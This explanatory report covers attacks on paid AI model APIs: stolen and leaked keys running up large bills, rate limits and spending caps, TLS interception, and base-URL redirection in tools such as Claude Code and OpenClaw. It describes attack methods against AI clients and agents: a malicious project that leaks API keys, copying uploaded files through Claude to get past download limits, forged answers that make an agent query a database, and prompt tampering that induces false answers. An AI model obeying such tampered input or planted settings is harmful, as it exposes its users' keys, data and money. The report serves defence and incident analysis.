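Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug on 2 December after seeing examples from its own websites. It began blocking the exposed keys that Leon had found, but a general fix took much longer. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini started rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. Google planned to stop accepting the old type of key altogether by September.

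A family tyre shop in Brazil lost money nine days before the June change. Its owner describes the theft in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum. He had created a Maps key in 2021 and enabled Gemini in December 2025 to build a small tool for classifying tyres. Someone tested the old key with one call on 8 June, one on 9 June and 104 at noon UTC on 10 June. The main attack began three hours later, with 515,226 calls in the first hour, or 143 per second, and 78,886 in the second hour.

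Google's billing system charged the shop's credit card four times in 31 minutes, for 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 reais. The next charge failed because the card had reached its limit. In all, the owner reports about $7,500 in charges and another $6,500 pending, for an account that normally cost $44 a month. Google's automatic warning of suspicious activity came two hours after the attack, and the usage took ten hours to appear in the billing data. Limits on the shop's website would not have helped, because the thief sent requests directly to Google.

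Other victims had similar losses. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reports on a three-person firm in Mexico whose key someone else used for two days in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant who had forgotten about a key in a published project. One developer told Truffle Security of a million-dollar bill.

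### Theft or sabotage?

Kelly and colleagues defined a denial-of-wallet attack as one whose purpose is to run up the victim's bill. None of these incidents is an established case, because nobody has shown that any of the attackers mainly wanted to cause a loss. In a theft of service, the attacker wants the model's output and the bill is a side effect.

Several of them look like theft. Unit 42 connected its cases to transfer stations, and Vercel also attributes this kind of abuse to resale. In the tyre shop's case, the attacker started 43 video generations and made 66 file downloads, which would be pointless for someone who only wanted to run up the bill. The average call cost about 2.4 cents, and a saboteur could have sent fewer, far more expensive requests, although a careless one might not have bothered.

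The cause is less clear in *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, another forum thread. A customer reports more than a billion requests in about a month. Google refused 99% of them with a rate-limit error, and the remaining 1% cost $6,909. A thief who wanted usable answers had little reason to keep sending requests at that rate, but a badly written program would also keep sending them.

The lack of proven sabotage is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A bill shows what someone used, but seldom why. If an attacker slowly ran up a chatbot's usage, it would look like a growing number of customers, so the victim might never report it. Research on free-tier abuse doesn't settle the question either, because Hou and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks intended only to exhaust resources or cause financial harm. Experiments with long-reasoning prompts show that an attacker could make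 each request expensive, but they don't show that anyone has done so to ruin a victim.

Whether the attacker is a thief or a saboteur may make little practical difference to the victim, since a thief who resells access can bankrupt a small company without meaning to. But the attacker's motive does affect which defences are likely to work. Making stolen access harder to resell would discourage thieves but not saboteurs.

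### What happens to a disputed bill

Unit 42 says that victims have "very little recourse" to recover the money. Accounts from Google's customers are more mixed. In the thread about the $6,909 bill, the customer quotes a reply from Google support saying that it generally counts usage as "valid", even if unintended, unless Google's own mistake led to it. Support had still asked a specialised team to look at the case. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, the customer was still waiting for a decision after two months.

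| Victim | Charges | Response at the time of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Three-person firm in Mexico | About $82,000 in two days | No reduction from Google |
| Education start-up in India | About $80,000 in a few hours | Google took off 75%, leaving $20,000 |
| Owner of a Maps key from 2018 | About $19,000 | No decision after two months |
| British company | £14,500 in a day | Partial refund from its bank; Google still investigating |
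| Tyre shop in Brazil | About $14,000, part of it pending | No decision after five days and three support agents |

These reports come from the victims, and people with a large unresolved bill have the most reason to post on a forum. The reports can't show how often Google gives refunds or how much it usually returns. They also concern only one provider.

Even customers who win a dispute may not get cash back. The tyre shop's owner complained that Google was giving some customers credit for future cloud services instead. He estimated that he would need about five years to use up such a credit at his normal rate of spending, while interest was already building on his credit-card debt. He and other customers in the thread also disputed the charges with their banks.

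The main disagreement is over what counts as Google's error. The tyre shop's owner argues that he could not have restricted his 2021 key against a service that didn't exist yet, and that Google later gave the key new powers without warning him. Google's decision to treat the behaviour as a bug supports his argument. But Google formally classified it as a privilege escalation that allowed reading, which concerns access to data and doesn't settle who owes the money. The argument is much weaker for customers who leaked a key they had created for Gemini. In *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, a developer asked Google for a credit after including such a key in the JavaScript that his site sent to every visitor.

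## What can rate limits and spending caps stop?

Customers can't count on a refund after an attack, but they can limit in advance how much an attacker can use. Rate limits usually restrict use per minute, while a spending cap stops service once the bill reaches a set amount. Providers impose both, and customers can add stricter ones. Both work on traffic with a valid key, so they don't replace edge filtering, which handles floods of unauthenticated requests.

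### The token bucket

Many rate limiters use an algorithm called the token bucket. The name is older than language models, and the "tokens" in the bucket are units of permission rather than pieces of text. A unit can stand for one request, one model token or a fraction of a cent. The algorithm has four rules:

1. The bucket holds at most B units and starts full.
2. New units arrive at a steady rate of r per second, and any that don't fit are lost.
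3. When a request comes in, the limiter works out its price in units. If the bucket holds enough, the limiter removes them and admits the request.
4. If the bucket holds too few, the limiter refuses the request or makes it wait, and removes nothing.

During a period of t seconds, a client can use whatever was in the bucket at the start, which is at most B, plus whatever arrives, which is at most rt. Therefore

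units admitted in time t ≤ B + rt

Suppose each request uses one unit, B is 60 and r is one per second. A client that has been idle can send a burst of 60 requests, the most B allows, and then one per second, which makes 120 in the first minute. Over a whole day the limit is 86,460, so the long-run average depends almost entirely on r.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket and warns that the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, which amounts to a very small bucket. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* gives the same warning. A small bucket protects the servers from bursts, but it also rejects requests from a legitimate program that sends ten at once and then none for a minute.

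### Why counting requests is not enough

An attacker who can make a model write longer answers can increase the provider's work without sending more requests. A limit of 60 requests per minute allows 12,000 output tokens a minute if each answer has 200 tokens, but 1.92 million, or 160 times as many, if each has 32,000.

Long answers also pile up. On average,

requests running at once = requests started per second × seconds each one takes

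At 50 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds and a 32,000-token answer takes 640 seconds. A client limited to one request per second can therefore have about 4 requests running at once with the shorter answers, or 640 with the longer ones, and every running request holds accelerator memory.

### Charging for an answer of unknown length

A limiter that counts tokens instead of requests solves this problem, but it has to admit each request before anyone knows how long the answer will be. It can reserve enough tokens for the longest permitted answer, or subtract tokens as the model writes them.

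OpenAI's method is close to reserving tokens in advance. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, each request counts against the customer's allowance as either the maximum output the client has set or the estimated length of the prompt, whichever is larger. A request with a 500-token prompt and a 10,000-token maximum counts as 10,000 tokens, even if the answer has only 200. A customer allowed a million tokens per minute could send only 100 such requests, which would use about 70,000 tokens. OpenAI therefore advises customers to set the maximum close to the length they expect the answer to be.

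Anthropic estimates input tokens at the start of a request and corrects the estimate later, but it counts output tokens only as the model produces them. The maximum output that the client sets doesn't count toward the limit. This is fairer to customers who set a high maximum and seldom need it, but it gives weaker protection against bursts. If the limit is 400,000 output tokens per minute and each answer arrives at 80 tokens per second, about 83 simultaneous answers would reach it. If a client managed to start 1,000 at once, the model would produce 4.8 million tokens in the first minute, unless the limiter interrupted answers already in progress. A limiter can deduct the excess from the client's future allowance and refuse new requests until the refill has covered it, which keeps the long-run average within the limit but doesn't prevent the initial burst.

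A limiter can also reserve the maximum and return the unused units when the answer ends. This prevents the burst, and an honest customer loses access to the extra units only until then.

According to Google's *Rate limits*, the Gemini API's per-minute token limit counts only input tokens, so a 60-token puzzle that leads to 30,000 tokens of reasoning would count as only 60 tokens. Google's separate limit on spending over ten minutes is better suited to catching such requests.

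### What the providers enforce

All three companies sort customers into tiers, and higher tiers have higher limits. OpenAI and Google base the tiers on payments, while Anthropic bases them on usage history and account standing. The table compares their ordinary pay-as-you-go limits. Google's enterprise platform has different limits, including a ceiling of 30,000 requests per minute for each model in each region, according to Google Cloud's *Standard PayGo*.

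| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limits | Per minute; per day in some cases | Per minute | Per minute and per day |
| Token limits | Larger of prompt estimate and output maximum | Uncached input and actual output, counted separately | Input only |
| Who shares a limit | Organisation or project | Organisation or workspace | Project |
| Example from the first standard paid tier, per minute | Astra models: 5,000 requests, 1 million tokens | Opus 5.5: 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens, 400,000 output tokens | Varies by account |
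| Provider's monthly spending ceilings, by paid tier | $500, $5,000, $200,000 | $500, $1,000, $200,000 | $250, $2,000, $20,000 to over $100,000 |
| Caps the customer can set | Organisation, project or key | Organisation or workspace | Project |

New Anthropic customers may start below these figures, in an evaluation tier. OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic can grow. Once a customer reaches a million input tokens per minute, OpenAI recommends increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and it may refuse requests after a sharper rise even if the customer is within the other limits. This slows an attack through a large customer's application, but it can also cause errors for legitimate users when a product suddenly becomes popular.

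Rate limits on their own do little to protect a customer's money. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, so an attacker using a million a minute could reach the $500 ceiling of OpenAI's first paid tier in ten minutes. In the top tier, where the limit for Astra is 40 million tokens per minute, an attacker using the full limit for output would spend $2,000 a minute and reach the $200,000 ceiling in 100 minutes. In Anthropic's top tier, an attacker using the full input and output allowances for Opus 5.5 without caching would spend $80 a minute and reach $200,000 in about 42 hours.

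The ceilings don't fit small customers well either. An organisation qualifies for OpenAI's top tier after buying $500 of credit in total, and its monthly ceiling is then 400 times the total it has spent. Customers who want a limit that matches their normal bill have to set one themselves.

### Alerts, hard caps and late accounting

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which sends a notification but lets traffic continue, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. The customer has to turn on enforcement for the hard limit. OpenAI's project budgets used to work only as alerts, which a customer complained about in the company forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. Anyone following advice from that period may believe that no hard limit exists, or that a project budget acts as one.

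Anthropic stops a customer's traffic when spending reaches either the ceiling it sets for the customer's tier or the customer's own cap. If an attacker uses up the tier's ceiling on 2 September, service stays off until 1 October unless Anthropic raises the limit. In March 2026, Google introduced caps for individual projects and ceilings that pause every project on a billing account. Stephen and Babar (2026) announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the project caps take effect with a delay of about ten minutes, and that customers must pay for usage during that time.

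That delay can cost far more than the cap:

spending beyond the cap ≤ spending per minute × minutes of delay

The thief who used the Brazilian tyre shop's key spent about $200 a minute in the first hour. With a ten-minute delay, a $50 cap could still have led to a bill of about $2,000. Groq's *Spend limits* gives a similar delay of 10 to 15 minutes for its model API and says customers might exceed their limit "by a small amount", but the amount is small only if the attacker spends slowly. OpenAI also acknowledges some delay but gives no figure. According to Google's *Billing*, batch jobs and long agent sessions can also exceed a project's cap.

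Google's ten-minute spending limit addresses fast theft more directly. The limit is $10, $50 or $200 depending on the tier, though it doesn't apply to every account. At $10 per ten minutes, two hours of abuse could cost about $120. The tyre shop lost about $14,000, most of it in an hour, so in June 2026 this limit either didn't exist, didn't cover the shop's account or didn't work.

Automatic promotion to a higher tier can raise an account's spending ceiling during an attack. An account qualifies for Google's third tier, where the monthly ceiling is at least $20,000, once it has paid $1,000 in total and more than 30 days have passed since its first payment. The upgrade usually takes less than ten minutes. If a thief's usage triggers charges to the owner's card, those payments may count towards the promotion. Promotion does not change a cap that the customer has set.

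Even a monthly spending cap that works perfectly lets an attacker use the whole month's budget in a day. The potential loss is greatest on the first of the month, when none of the budget has been spent.

### Limits on a single request

The most direct defence against long-reasoning prompts is a maximum output length. GPT-6 Astra can generate up to 128,000 tokens per request, according to OpenAI, so one answer could cost $6.40. With a 2,000-token limit, it would cost at most 10 cents. The limit works equally well against an attacker's own puzzles and decoys hidden in web pages, and unlike prompt detectors, it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

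The cap also cuts off answers to hard but legitimate questions, such as the competition problems that took almost 12,000 tokens on average in the tests by Liu and colleagues. OpenAI's limit covers reasoning tokens as well as the visible answer, so a reasoning model may use up the whole allowance before it starts to reply. The customer then pays for 2,000 tokens and gets no answer. A cap of this size suits a shop's support chatbot much better than a coding assistant.

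Lowering the reasoning effort makes this less likely. GPT-6 Astra has five settings, from low to max, and OpenAI's sample code for the smaller GPT-6 Luna turns reasoning off. These settings influence how long the model reasons but don't set a fixed limit. They also don't prevent long visible answers, which ThinkTrap got even from models with no reasoning phase. Low settings also somewhat reduce accuracy on multi-step questions.

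Inputs need a limit too, and OWASP recommends rejecting any above a reasonable size. This stops an attacker from pasting a 200,000-token document into a chat box, but it also stops a customer from submitting a long contract they want help with.

A timeout limits how long the client waits. At 80 tokens per second, a 60-second timeout limits the output to about 4,800 tokens, but only if the provider stops generating when the client disconnects. If generation continues, the customer may pay for an answer that nobody receives and then pay again for a retry. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes how Amazon chooses timeouts for calls between its own services. Engineers decide what share of good requests they are willing to cut off, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout to the time within which the other 99.9% finish. This method works less well for a general-purpose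 model. If one legitimate request in a hundred takes five minutes, a timeout long enough for it to finish will also let most attacks finish.

### Limits on many requests

A per-user quota limits how much each person can use an application. OpenAI recommends that customers who offer programmatic access or bulk processing set one, and enforce it with a hard cap or a manual review of users who exceed it. The quota stops a single user from running up the bill or taking over a support chatbot for unrelated work, as the makers of Chipotlai Max did. It also inconveniences the few honest users who need the service most.

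The difficulty is deciding who counts as one user. A visitor can delete a cookie in seconds. An internet address takes a little more effort to change, but everyone in an office may share one, so a strict limit per address can lock out a whole company. Requiring a login with a verified phone number makes extra identities more expensive but also drives away some visitors.

Attackers can get around any quota by opening more accounts. With k accounts, each allowed q requests a day at a maximum cost of c, the total daily exposure is kqc. In Liu and colleagues' threat model, an attacker spreads puzzles over several free or subscription accounts. Fair scheduling has the same weakness. Providers reduce k by making accounts more expensive or slower to set up. Google requires both payments and a waiting period before it raises an account's tier, and Anthropic says that its low starting limits are partly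 meant to prevent fraud. Attackers who pay by the token get more throughput from extra accounts but still pay the same price per token.

A concurrency limit restricts how many requests can run at once. If each user may have two running, the client in the earlier example could hold 2 places instead of 640, however long the answers were. This protects accelerator memory and the application's own connections. It only loosely limits the daily bill, because a user with two requests always running at 80 tokens per second each could still generate 13.8 million tokens a day. It also hinders people who process many documents in parallel.

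Prepaid credit limits the total loss to the balance, unless automatic top-ups are on. Google lets customers who need top-ups set a monthly limit on them. But Google warns that it may cut off usage late, in which case the balance goes negative and Google deducts the difference from the next purchase. When the balance reaches zero, every key in every project on the billing account stops working at once. A company that runs its public chatbot and its internal tools on one account can therefore lose both to an attack on the chatbot. Unused credit expires after a year, and Google normally doesn't refund it.

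Agents need limits on whole tasks. A maximum output length applies to one call, and an agent may make dozens. If each call adds g tokens and the agent resends the entire history, then after n calls the model has reread

g × n(n − 1) / 2 tokens

An agent that writes 12,000 tokens per call, as in the earlier example of a malicious tool server, rereads 14.7 million tokens over 50 calls. At Claude Fable 5.2's full input price, that rereading would cost about $118, compared with $24 for the 600,000 tokens the agent wrote. Caching would remove most of the $118. A limit on the number of calls controls this cost only roughly, because ten calls with long histories can cost more than fifty short ones. A dollar budget per task is more precise. Either limit will sometimes stop the agent partway through a legitimate task, and a task that takes a person a whole day may be hard to distinguish from a loop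 until it ends.

### When one user exhausts everyone's allowance

All users of an application share one allowance, and how easily one of them can exhaust it depends on how the provider counts tokens. If an application in OpenAI's first paid tier lets the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer, each request counts as at least 32,000 tokens, even if the answer is one line long. At that rate, 31 requests use up an allowance of a million tokens per minute, so one person sending a message every two seconds could keep the chatbot nearly unusable for everyone else. If the developer lowers the maximum to 1,000 tokens and prompts are short, the same attack takes 1,000 requests a minute.

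Under Anthropic's method, short answers use little of the allowance, whatever maximum the developer has set. To use it up, the attacker has to make the model write 400,000 tokens every minute, which takes about 83 simultaneous answers at 80 tokens per second. Limiting each user to one or two requests at a time would prevent one person from doing this.

Developers can also contain the damage by dividing their rate limit between workspaces or projects. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute that caps one workspace at 30,000, leaving 10,000 for the others. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains that customers can manage request and token limits for each project. These limits protect other workspaces and projects, but only a per-user quota leaves some capacity for other users of the application under attack.

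### Retries

Once an allowance runs out, the provider refuses requests with error 429, the standard code for too many requests. Most client software then retries automatically. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so a client that keeps resending may never get back under it. When the provider is short of capacity, thousands of customers may retry at once and create a retry storm, in which the extra requests keep the service overloaded after the original cause has gone. In Microsoft's September 2026 failure, retries added load to machines that were already failing.

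Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. The Amazon Builders' Library gives the example of five layers with three attempts each. If the database at the bottom fails, one request at the top turns into 3⁵ = 243 attempts. A chatbot can easily have three such layers: the web page, the server and the provider's client library. OpenAI therefore tells developers to turn off the library's retries or count them towards their own limit.

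Exponential backoff makes each client wait longer after every failure, typically by doubling the delay up to a maximum. This reduces the number of attempts but leaves them synchronised. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) points out that clients which fail together also wait together, then return in clusters. The remedy is jitter, a random change to each delay. In the version known as full jitter, which Bhayani, in *Solving the Thundering Herd Problem*, writes as a formula, the wait before retry n is

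wait = a random time between 0 and min(M, 2ⁿ) seconds

where M is the longest delay allowed. Suppose 1,000 clients fail at the same instant. With plain backoff, all 1,000 return exactly two seconds later, and if they fail again, all 1,000 return four seconds after that. With full jitter, the first retries arrive at about 500 per second, and the second round peaks at about 250 per second. Brooker, in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, added a note in 2023 that most of Amazon's client libraries now support the technique.

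Backoff still needs a limit on the number of attempts, because clients that reach the longest delay would otherwise keep retrying at that rate forever. Amazon also limits retries with a token bucket, which lets clients retry freely while the bucket has tokens and then only at a fixed rate. If a server's error message gives a waiting time, the client should wait at least that long and add some jitter.

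Some errors are not worth retrying. When an Anthropic customer reaches the monthly spending cap, the API returns 429, the same code as for a temporary limit, but without a waiting time. A program that checks only the code could keep retrying until the first of the next month. Backoff stops honest clients from making an attack worse, but an attacker can ignore it.

### Settings for a small public chatbot

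Consider a shop whose chatbot answers about 500 questions a day. It uses a mid-priced model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is what Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI for GPT-6 Sol. An ordinary question takes 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens and costs 0.6 cents, so a normal day costs $3. The developer might choose these settings:

| Control | Setting |
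|---|---|
| Input, including instructions and history | At most 4,000 tokens |
| Output, including reasoning | At most 1,000 tokens, with reasoning off or low |
| Each user | 30 requests a day, one at a time |
| Whole chatbot | Token bucket with B = 60 requests and r = 2 per minute |
| Retries | One, with jitter; each attempt uses a unit from the bucket |
| Paid tools, such as web search | None |
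| Provider account | Separate project, one permitted model, 250,000 tokens per minute, hard cap of $200 a month, alert at $50 |

A single request can cost at most 4,000 × $0.000002 + 1,000 × $0.00001, or 1.8 cents. The bucket allows at most 60 + 2 × 1,440 = 2,940 requests in a day, so the worst-case loss through the chatbot is 2,940 × $0.018 = $52.92 a day, ignoring the surcharge for caching text. On Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, which cost a twentieth as much at these lengths, the daily loss would be at most $2.65. An attack at the full rate on the mid-priced model would reach the monthly cap on the fourth day.

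A stolen key is worse, because the thief bypasses every limit inside the application and only the provider's controls remain. If the token limit covers all of the thief's output, 250,000 tokens a minute cost at most $2.50, and the thief can reach the $200 cap in as little as 80 minutes. If the provider records spending ten minutes late, the thief can spend up to $25 more, for a total of about $225 in one day.

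These settings protect the shop's money better than its availability. An attacker using 98 identities, with 30 requests each, can take everything the bucket admits in a day, and that many internet addresses can be rented cheaply. In a flood like the one against Vercel, with 1,300 requests a minute, each from a new address, an honest visitor would have about a 1 in 650 chance of getting an answer once the bucket was empty. OWASP recommends that applications degrade gracefully under such a load, so the shop could show a page of common questions and a contact form instead of an error.

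The developer could also measure the bucket in money. With a capacity of $2 and a refill of $10 a day, the worst-case daily loss through the chatbot falls from about $53 to $12. This requires the limiter to reserve the maximum cost of each request and return what the answer doesn't use. The $12 still pays for about 2,000 ordinary questions, four times the normal number. But it pays for only 666 of the most expensive ones, so an attacker would need only 23 identities, instead of 98, to exhaust the day's budget.

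## What does TLS protect on the way to a model, and how does it fail?

A spending cap limits what a thief can do with a stolen API key, while TLS is meant to stop anyone on the network from stealing the key or reading and changing prompts and answers. Its encryption does this well. None of the flaws that researchers reported in AI software in 2025 and 2026 required an attacker to break it. The client had either stopped checking which server it was connecting to or used an attacker's settings, which sent it to the wrong server.

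### How a connection starts

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard, a minor revision published in July 2026. TLS is meant to assure the client that it has reached the right server, let only the two ends read the data, and reveal any change made in transit. These protections should hold even if an attacker controls the whole network.

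When a shop's chatbot server calls a model API, it first sends a greeting that lists the encryption methods it supports and includes a temporary public value. The provider's server picks a method and returns a public value of its own. In the simplest version of this exchange, called Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a prime number p and a base g. The client has a secret number a and the server has a secret number b:

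client sends gᵃ mod p

server sends gᵇ mod p

shared secret = gᵃᵇ mod p

Here "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Take p = 23 and g = 5. If the client's secret is 7, it sends 5⁷ mod 23 = 17. If the server's secret is 3, it sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. The client then computes 10⁷ mod 23, the server computes 17³ mod 23, and both get 14. An observer sees 23, 5, 17 and 10. With numbers this small, the observer could find the secrets by trial and error, but at the sizes TLS uses nobody knows a practical way to find them. Real connections usually apply the same idea to points on an elliptic curve, and some add a method designed to withstand quantum computers. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the shared secret and encrypt everything they send from then on.

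The client can't tell from the exchange alone whose value it has received. An attacker on the route could run one exchange with the client and another with the provider, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes. To prevent this, the server sends a certificate, a file that ties a name such as api.openai.com to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a name, signs the certificate. The server also signs a digest of the handshake so far, using the certificate's matching private key. An attacker can copy the provider's certificate, which is public, but can't produce that signature or reuse an old one, because every handshake contains fresh values and the attacker doesn't have the private key. The two sides then exchange codes computed from their keys and the handshake messages, so they can detect an attempt to push them towards weaker encryption.

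TLS's protection depends on the client checking the server's certificate. The client has to confirm that a chain of signatures connects the certificate to a root certificate it already trusts, that the name matches the server it wanted, and that the certificate hasn't expired. Rescorla notes that the TLS standard lets the designers of other protocols and programs decide how to interpret certificates.

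After the handshake, the client sends its request in encrypted records. If anyone alters a record, the receiver detects the change, rejects the record, and ends the connection. The API key is part of the encrypted request, so a passive observer can't see it. TLS doesn't hide the length of the data, though, unless one side adds padding.

### Where the protection ends

TLS protects data only as far as the machine that completes the handshake. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that for customers of a router, that machine is the router. The client can use the certificate to check that it has reached the machine it asked for, but not to check what happens to the data afterwards.

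Many employers decrypt their staff's traffic, usually to look for malware or leaks of company data. The company installs its own root certificate on every work computer. When an employee's program connects to a model provider, an inspection proxy responds in the provider's place with a new certificate signed under the company's root. The program accepts this certificate, and the proxy opens a second connection to the real provider, which doesn't have to change anything. Cisco documents this for its Secure Access product, which can decrypt traffic to api.anthropic.com. *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* explains how developers use the same technique to debug their own programs.

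Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, now accepts such certificates without special setup. According to Anthropic, it trusts both its bundled root certificates and those in the operating system's store, provided it runs on recent enough software. This prevents many connection errors for companies, but it also lets anyone who gets a root certificate into that store impersonate Anthropic to the tool.

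Adding a root usually takes administrator rights, and an attacker who has those could copy the API key from the disk. Theft of the company's own signing key is more dangerous, because the thief could then impersonate any provider to every computer that trusts the company's root, without breaking into any of those computers. An attacker who breaks into the inspection proxy doesn't need to impersonate anyone, since the proxy already has everybody's prompts and API keys in plaintext.

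### Clients that accept any certificate

Developers sometimes turn off certificate checks to get past an error on a test server, then ship the program that way. Emlog Pro, a program for running blogs, shipped with these checks off for its connections to model providers. NVD's *CVE-2026-67598 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists four functions that skipped both the check that a trusted authority vouches for the certificate and the check that the certificate belongs to the right server. Users had no setting to turn the checks back on. Anyone positioned between the blog's server and the provider could present a certificate they had made themselves and read the API key from every request.

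A subtler flaw affected Coder, a platform companies use to run remote programming environments. Its AI Bridge Proxy carries model requests to the company's Coder server. By default, the proxy accepted any certificate from that server, according to OSV's *GHSA-84rm-42xw-mx52* (2026). It used a secure connection only if an administrator had set up a further proxy beyond it. An attacker between the proxy and the server could collect session tokens, users' own provider keys, and complete prompts and answers. Coder fixed the flaw in July 2026 after Anthropic's security team reported it.

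The exposed link ran between two parts of Coder's own software, so a customer who had tested only the connection to the model provider would have missed the flaw. If both parts ran on one machine and communicated internally, the flaw had practically no effect. Otherwise, an attacker first had to get between them, for example by ARP spoofing, in which a machine on a local network falsely claims another machine's address, or by DNS poisoning, which plants a false address for the server's name. When certificate checks work, diverting traffic this way only makes the connection fail.

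### Certificates that authorities issue by mistake

An attacker who obtains a genuine certificate for the provider's name can impersonate the provider even to a client that checks certificates properly. Certificate authorities commonly test whether an applicant controls a name by asking for a particular file on its web server or a particular entry in its DNS records. An attacker can pass this test by taking over the DNS records, or by sending the internet's routing system a false announcement that diverts the server's traffic to another machine for a few minutes.

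The attacker then has to redirect the victim's traffic to the same machine, which the same hijack may also do. The client sends its request because the certificate comes from a trusted authority, has the right name and is within its valid dates. Certificate authorities now repeat the test of domain control from several places on the internet, so a hijack that affects only one region may fail. An attacker who has broken into the authority itself can issue a certificate without passing the test.

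This attack takes far more skill than exploiting Emlog Pro, and a successful hijack of a large provider's address would probably attract attention quickly. It is also difficult to prevent by design. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router that hides its customers' traffic from its own operator, but they still assume that authorities don't issue false certificates for the providers' names.

### A changed base URL

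An attacker can much more easily get the client to connect to the attacker's own server. Most AI client software has a base URL setting, which is the address where it sends API requests. Customers change it to use a router or a company gateway. If an attacker can change it, the client makes an encrypted connection to the attacker's domain, for which the attacker holds a valid certificate. Every check succeeds because the client has reached the server named in its settings.

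Claude Code used to read this setting from a file inside the project folder. It normally asks the user whether to trust a new folder, but Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) report in *Caught in the Hook* that when a developer downloaded a malicious project and started the tool there, it sent several requests before the developer could answer. These contained the developer's full API key and apparently file names and recent notes on code changes. Their employer, the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 28 December and published an advisory the next month.

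Claude Code now sends nothing until the user approves. This removes the worst part of the flaw, but a malicious project could presumably still redirect a developer's requests once the developer approves it.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had a similar flaw in April 2026. According to GCVE, a settings file in the working folder could redirect requests meant for MiniMax, a Chinese model company, and expose the user's MiniMax key. The attack required the user to run OpenClaw in a folder the attacker controlled.

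Official severity scores give little idea of how easy these attacks are. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* scores the Claude Code flaw 5.3 out of 10, while the Emlog Pro flaw has 9.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-44992* (2026) gives the OpenClaw flaw 4.1. Yet an attacker needs a position on the network to exploit Emlog Pro, whereas an attacker can post a malicious project on a public website for anyone to download. The Claude Code score also assumes a low impact on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with what Donenfeld and Vanunu did with a key.

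### What the attacker gets

The API key is the most lasting thing an attacker can steal by intercepting a single request, because they can leave the network and keep using the key elsewhere.

Donenfeld and Vanunu tested how much stored data an attacker could reach with a stolen API key in Anthropic's workspaces, where a team's keys share access to uploaded files. Anthropic let users download files that Claude had generated, but not files they had uploaded. The researchers asked Claude to copy an uploaded file, and they could then download the copy. An attacker with a stolen key could therefore download files that other team members had uploaded. The attacker could also delete files or fill the workspace's 100 GB of storage.

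The attacker can also read prompts and documents. A single request late in an agent's session may expose source code the agent has read, the results of its tool calls and any passwords that appeared, because the request resends the session's history.

An attacker who stays on the connection can change the model's answers. In Emlog Pro, the model can call tools that query the blog's database and change its configuration. A false answer could request a database query. The blog's server would run the query and send the result in its next request, which the attacker would also intercept. An attacker with access to one network link would therefore get the contents of the database without logging in to the blog. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a shell command, so a careful user might notice a strange one.

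### Altering the question

An attacker who can change only the question may still be able to control the answer. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, tested this with seven models and 3,000 factual questions, 1,000 from each of three public datasets. The models had to answer from memory. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it normally answered correctly, then added an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or a statement about something unrelated. They ran each altered question ten times and judged the most common answer.

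The table shows how often the models then answered incorrectly, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | Instruction to answer wrongly | False statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 30% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 36% | 44% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 50% | 22% |
| Llama 2 13B | 76% | 65% | 39% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50% | 70% | 30% |
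| Average | 55% | 43% | 26% |

Fastowski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini did so badly in the first test because its training had made it especially likely to follow instructions. That is plausible, but the result would then reflect obedience rather than a failure of factual knowledge. Someone writing a multiple-choice quiz might have good reason to request wrong answers, and the model has no way to distinguish such a request from one inserted by somebody other than the user. The false statements are a better test of whether a model keeps giving answers that match its knowledge, and GPT-4o resisted them much better than the small models did.

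The attacks may not have caused all of the errors. The researchers selected the questions with randomness turned off, but ran the attacks with each model's default randomness and told the models to answer in one to three words. Either change could turn a correct answer into an incorrect one, so the results for unrelated statements in particular may be too high. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

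Fastowski and colleagues assume an attacker who controls something that handles the question before it reaches the model, such as a malicious browser extension, and who never sees the reply. The paper's subtitle uses the term "man-in-the-middle", but this attacker doesn't intercept a connection. TLS offers no protection here, because the extension changes the text before the client encrypts it. An attacker who had defeated TLS could write the false answer directly. They argue that changing the question is still the better method, because the model then states the falsehood in its usual style, which gives the user less reason to be suspicious. The style may matter in a long answer, but it hardly matters when the answer is just a date or a name.

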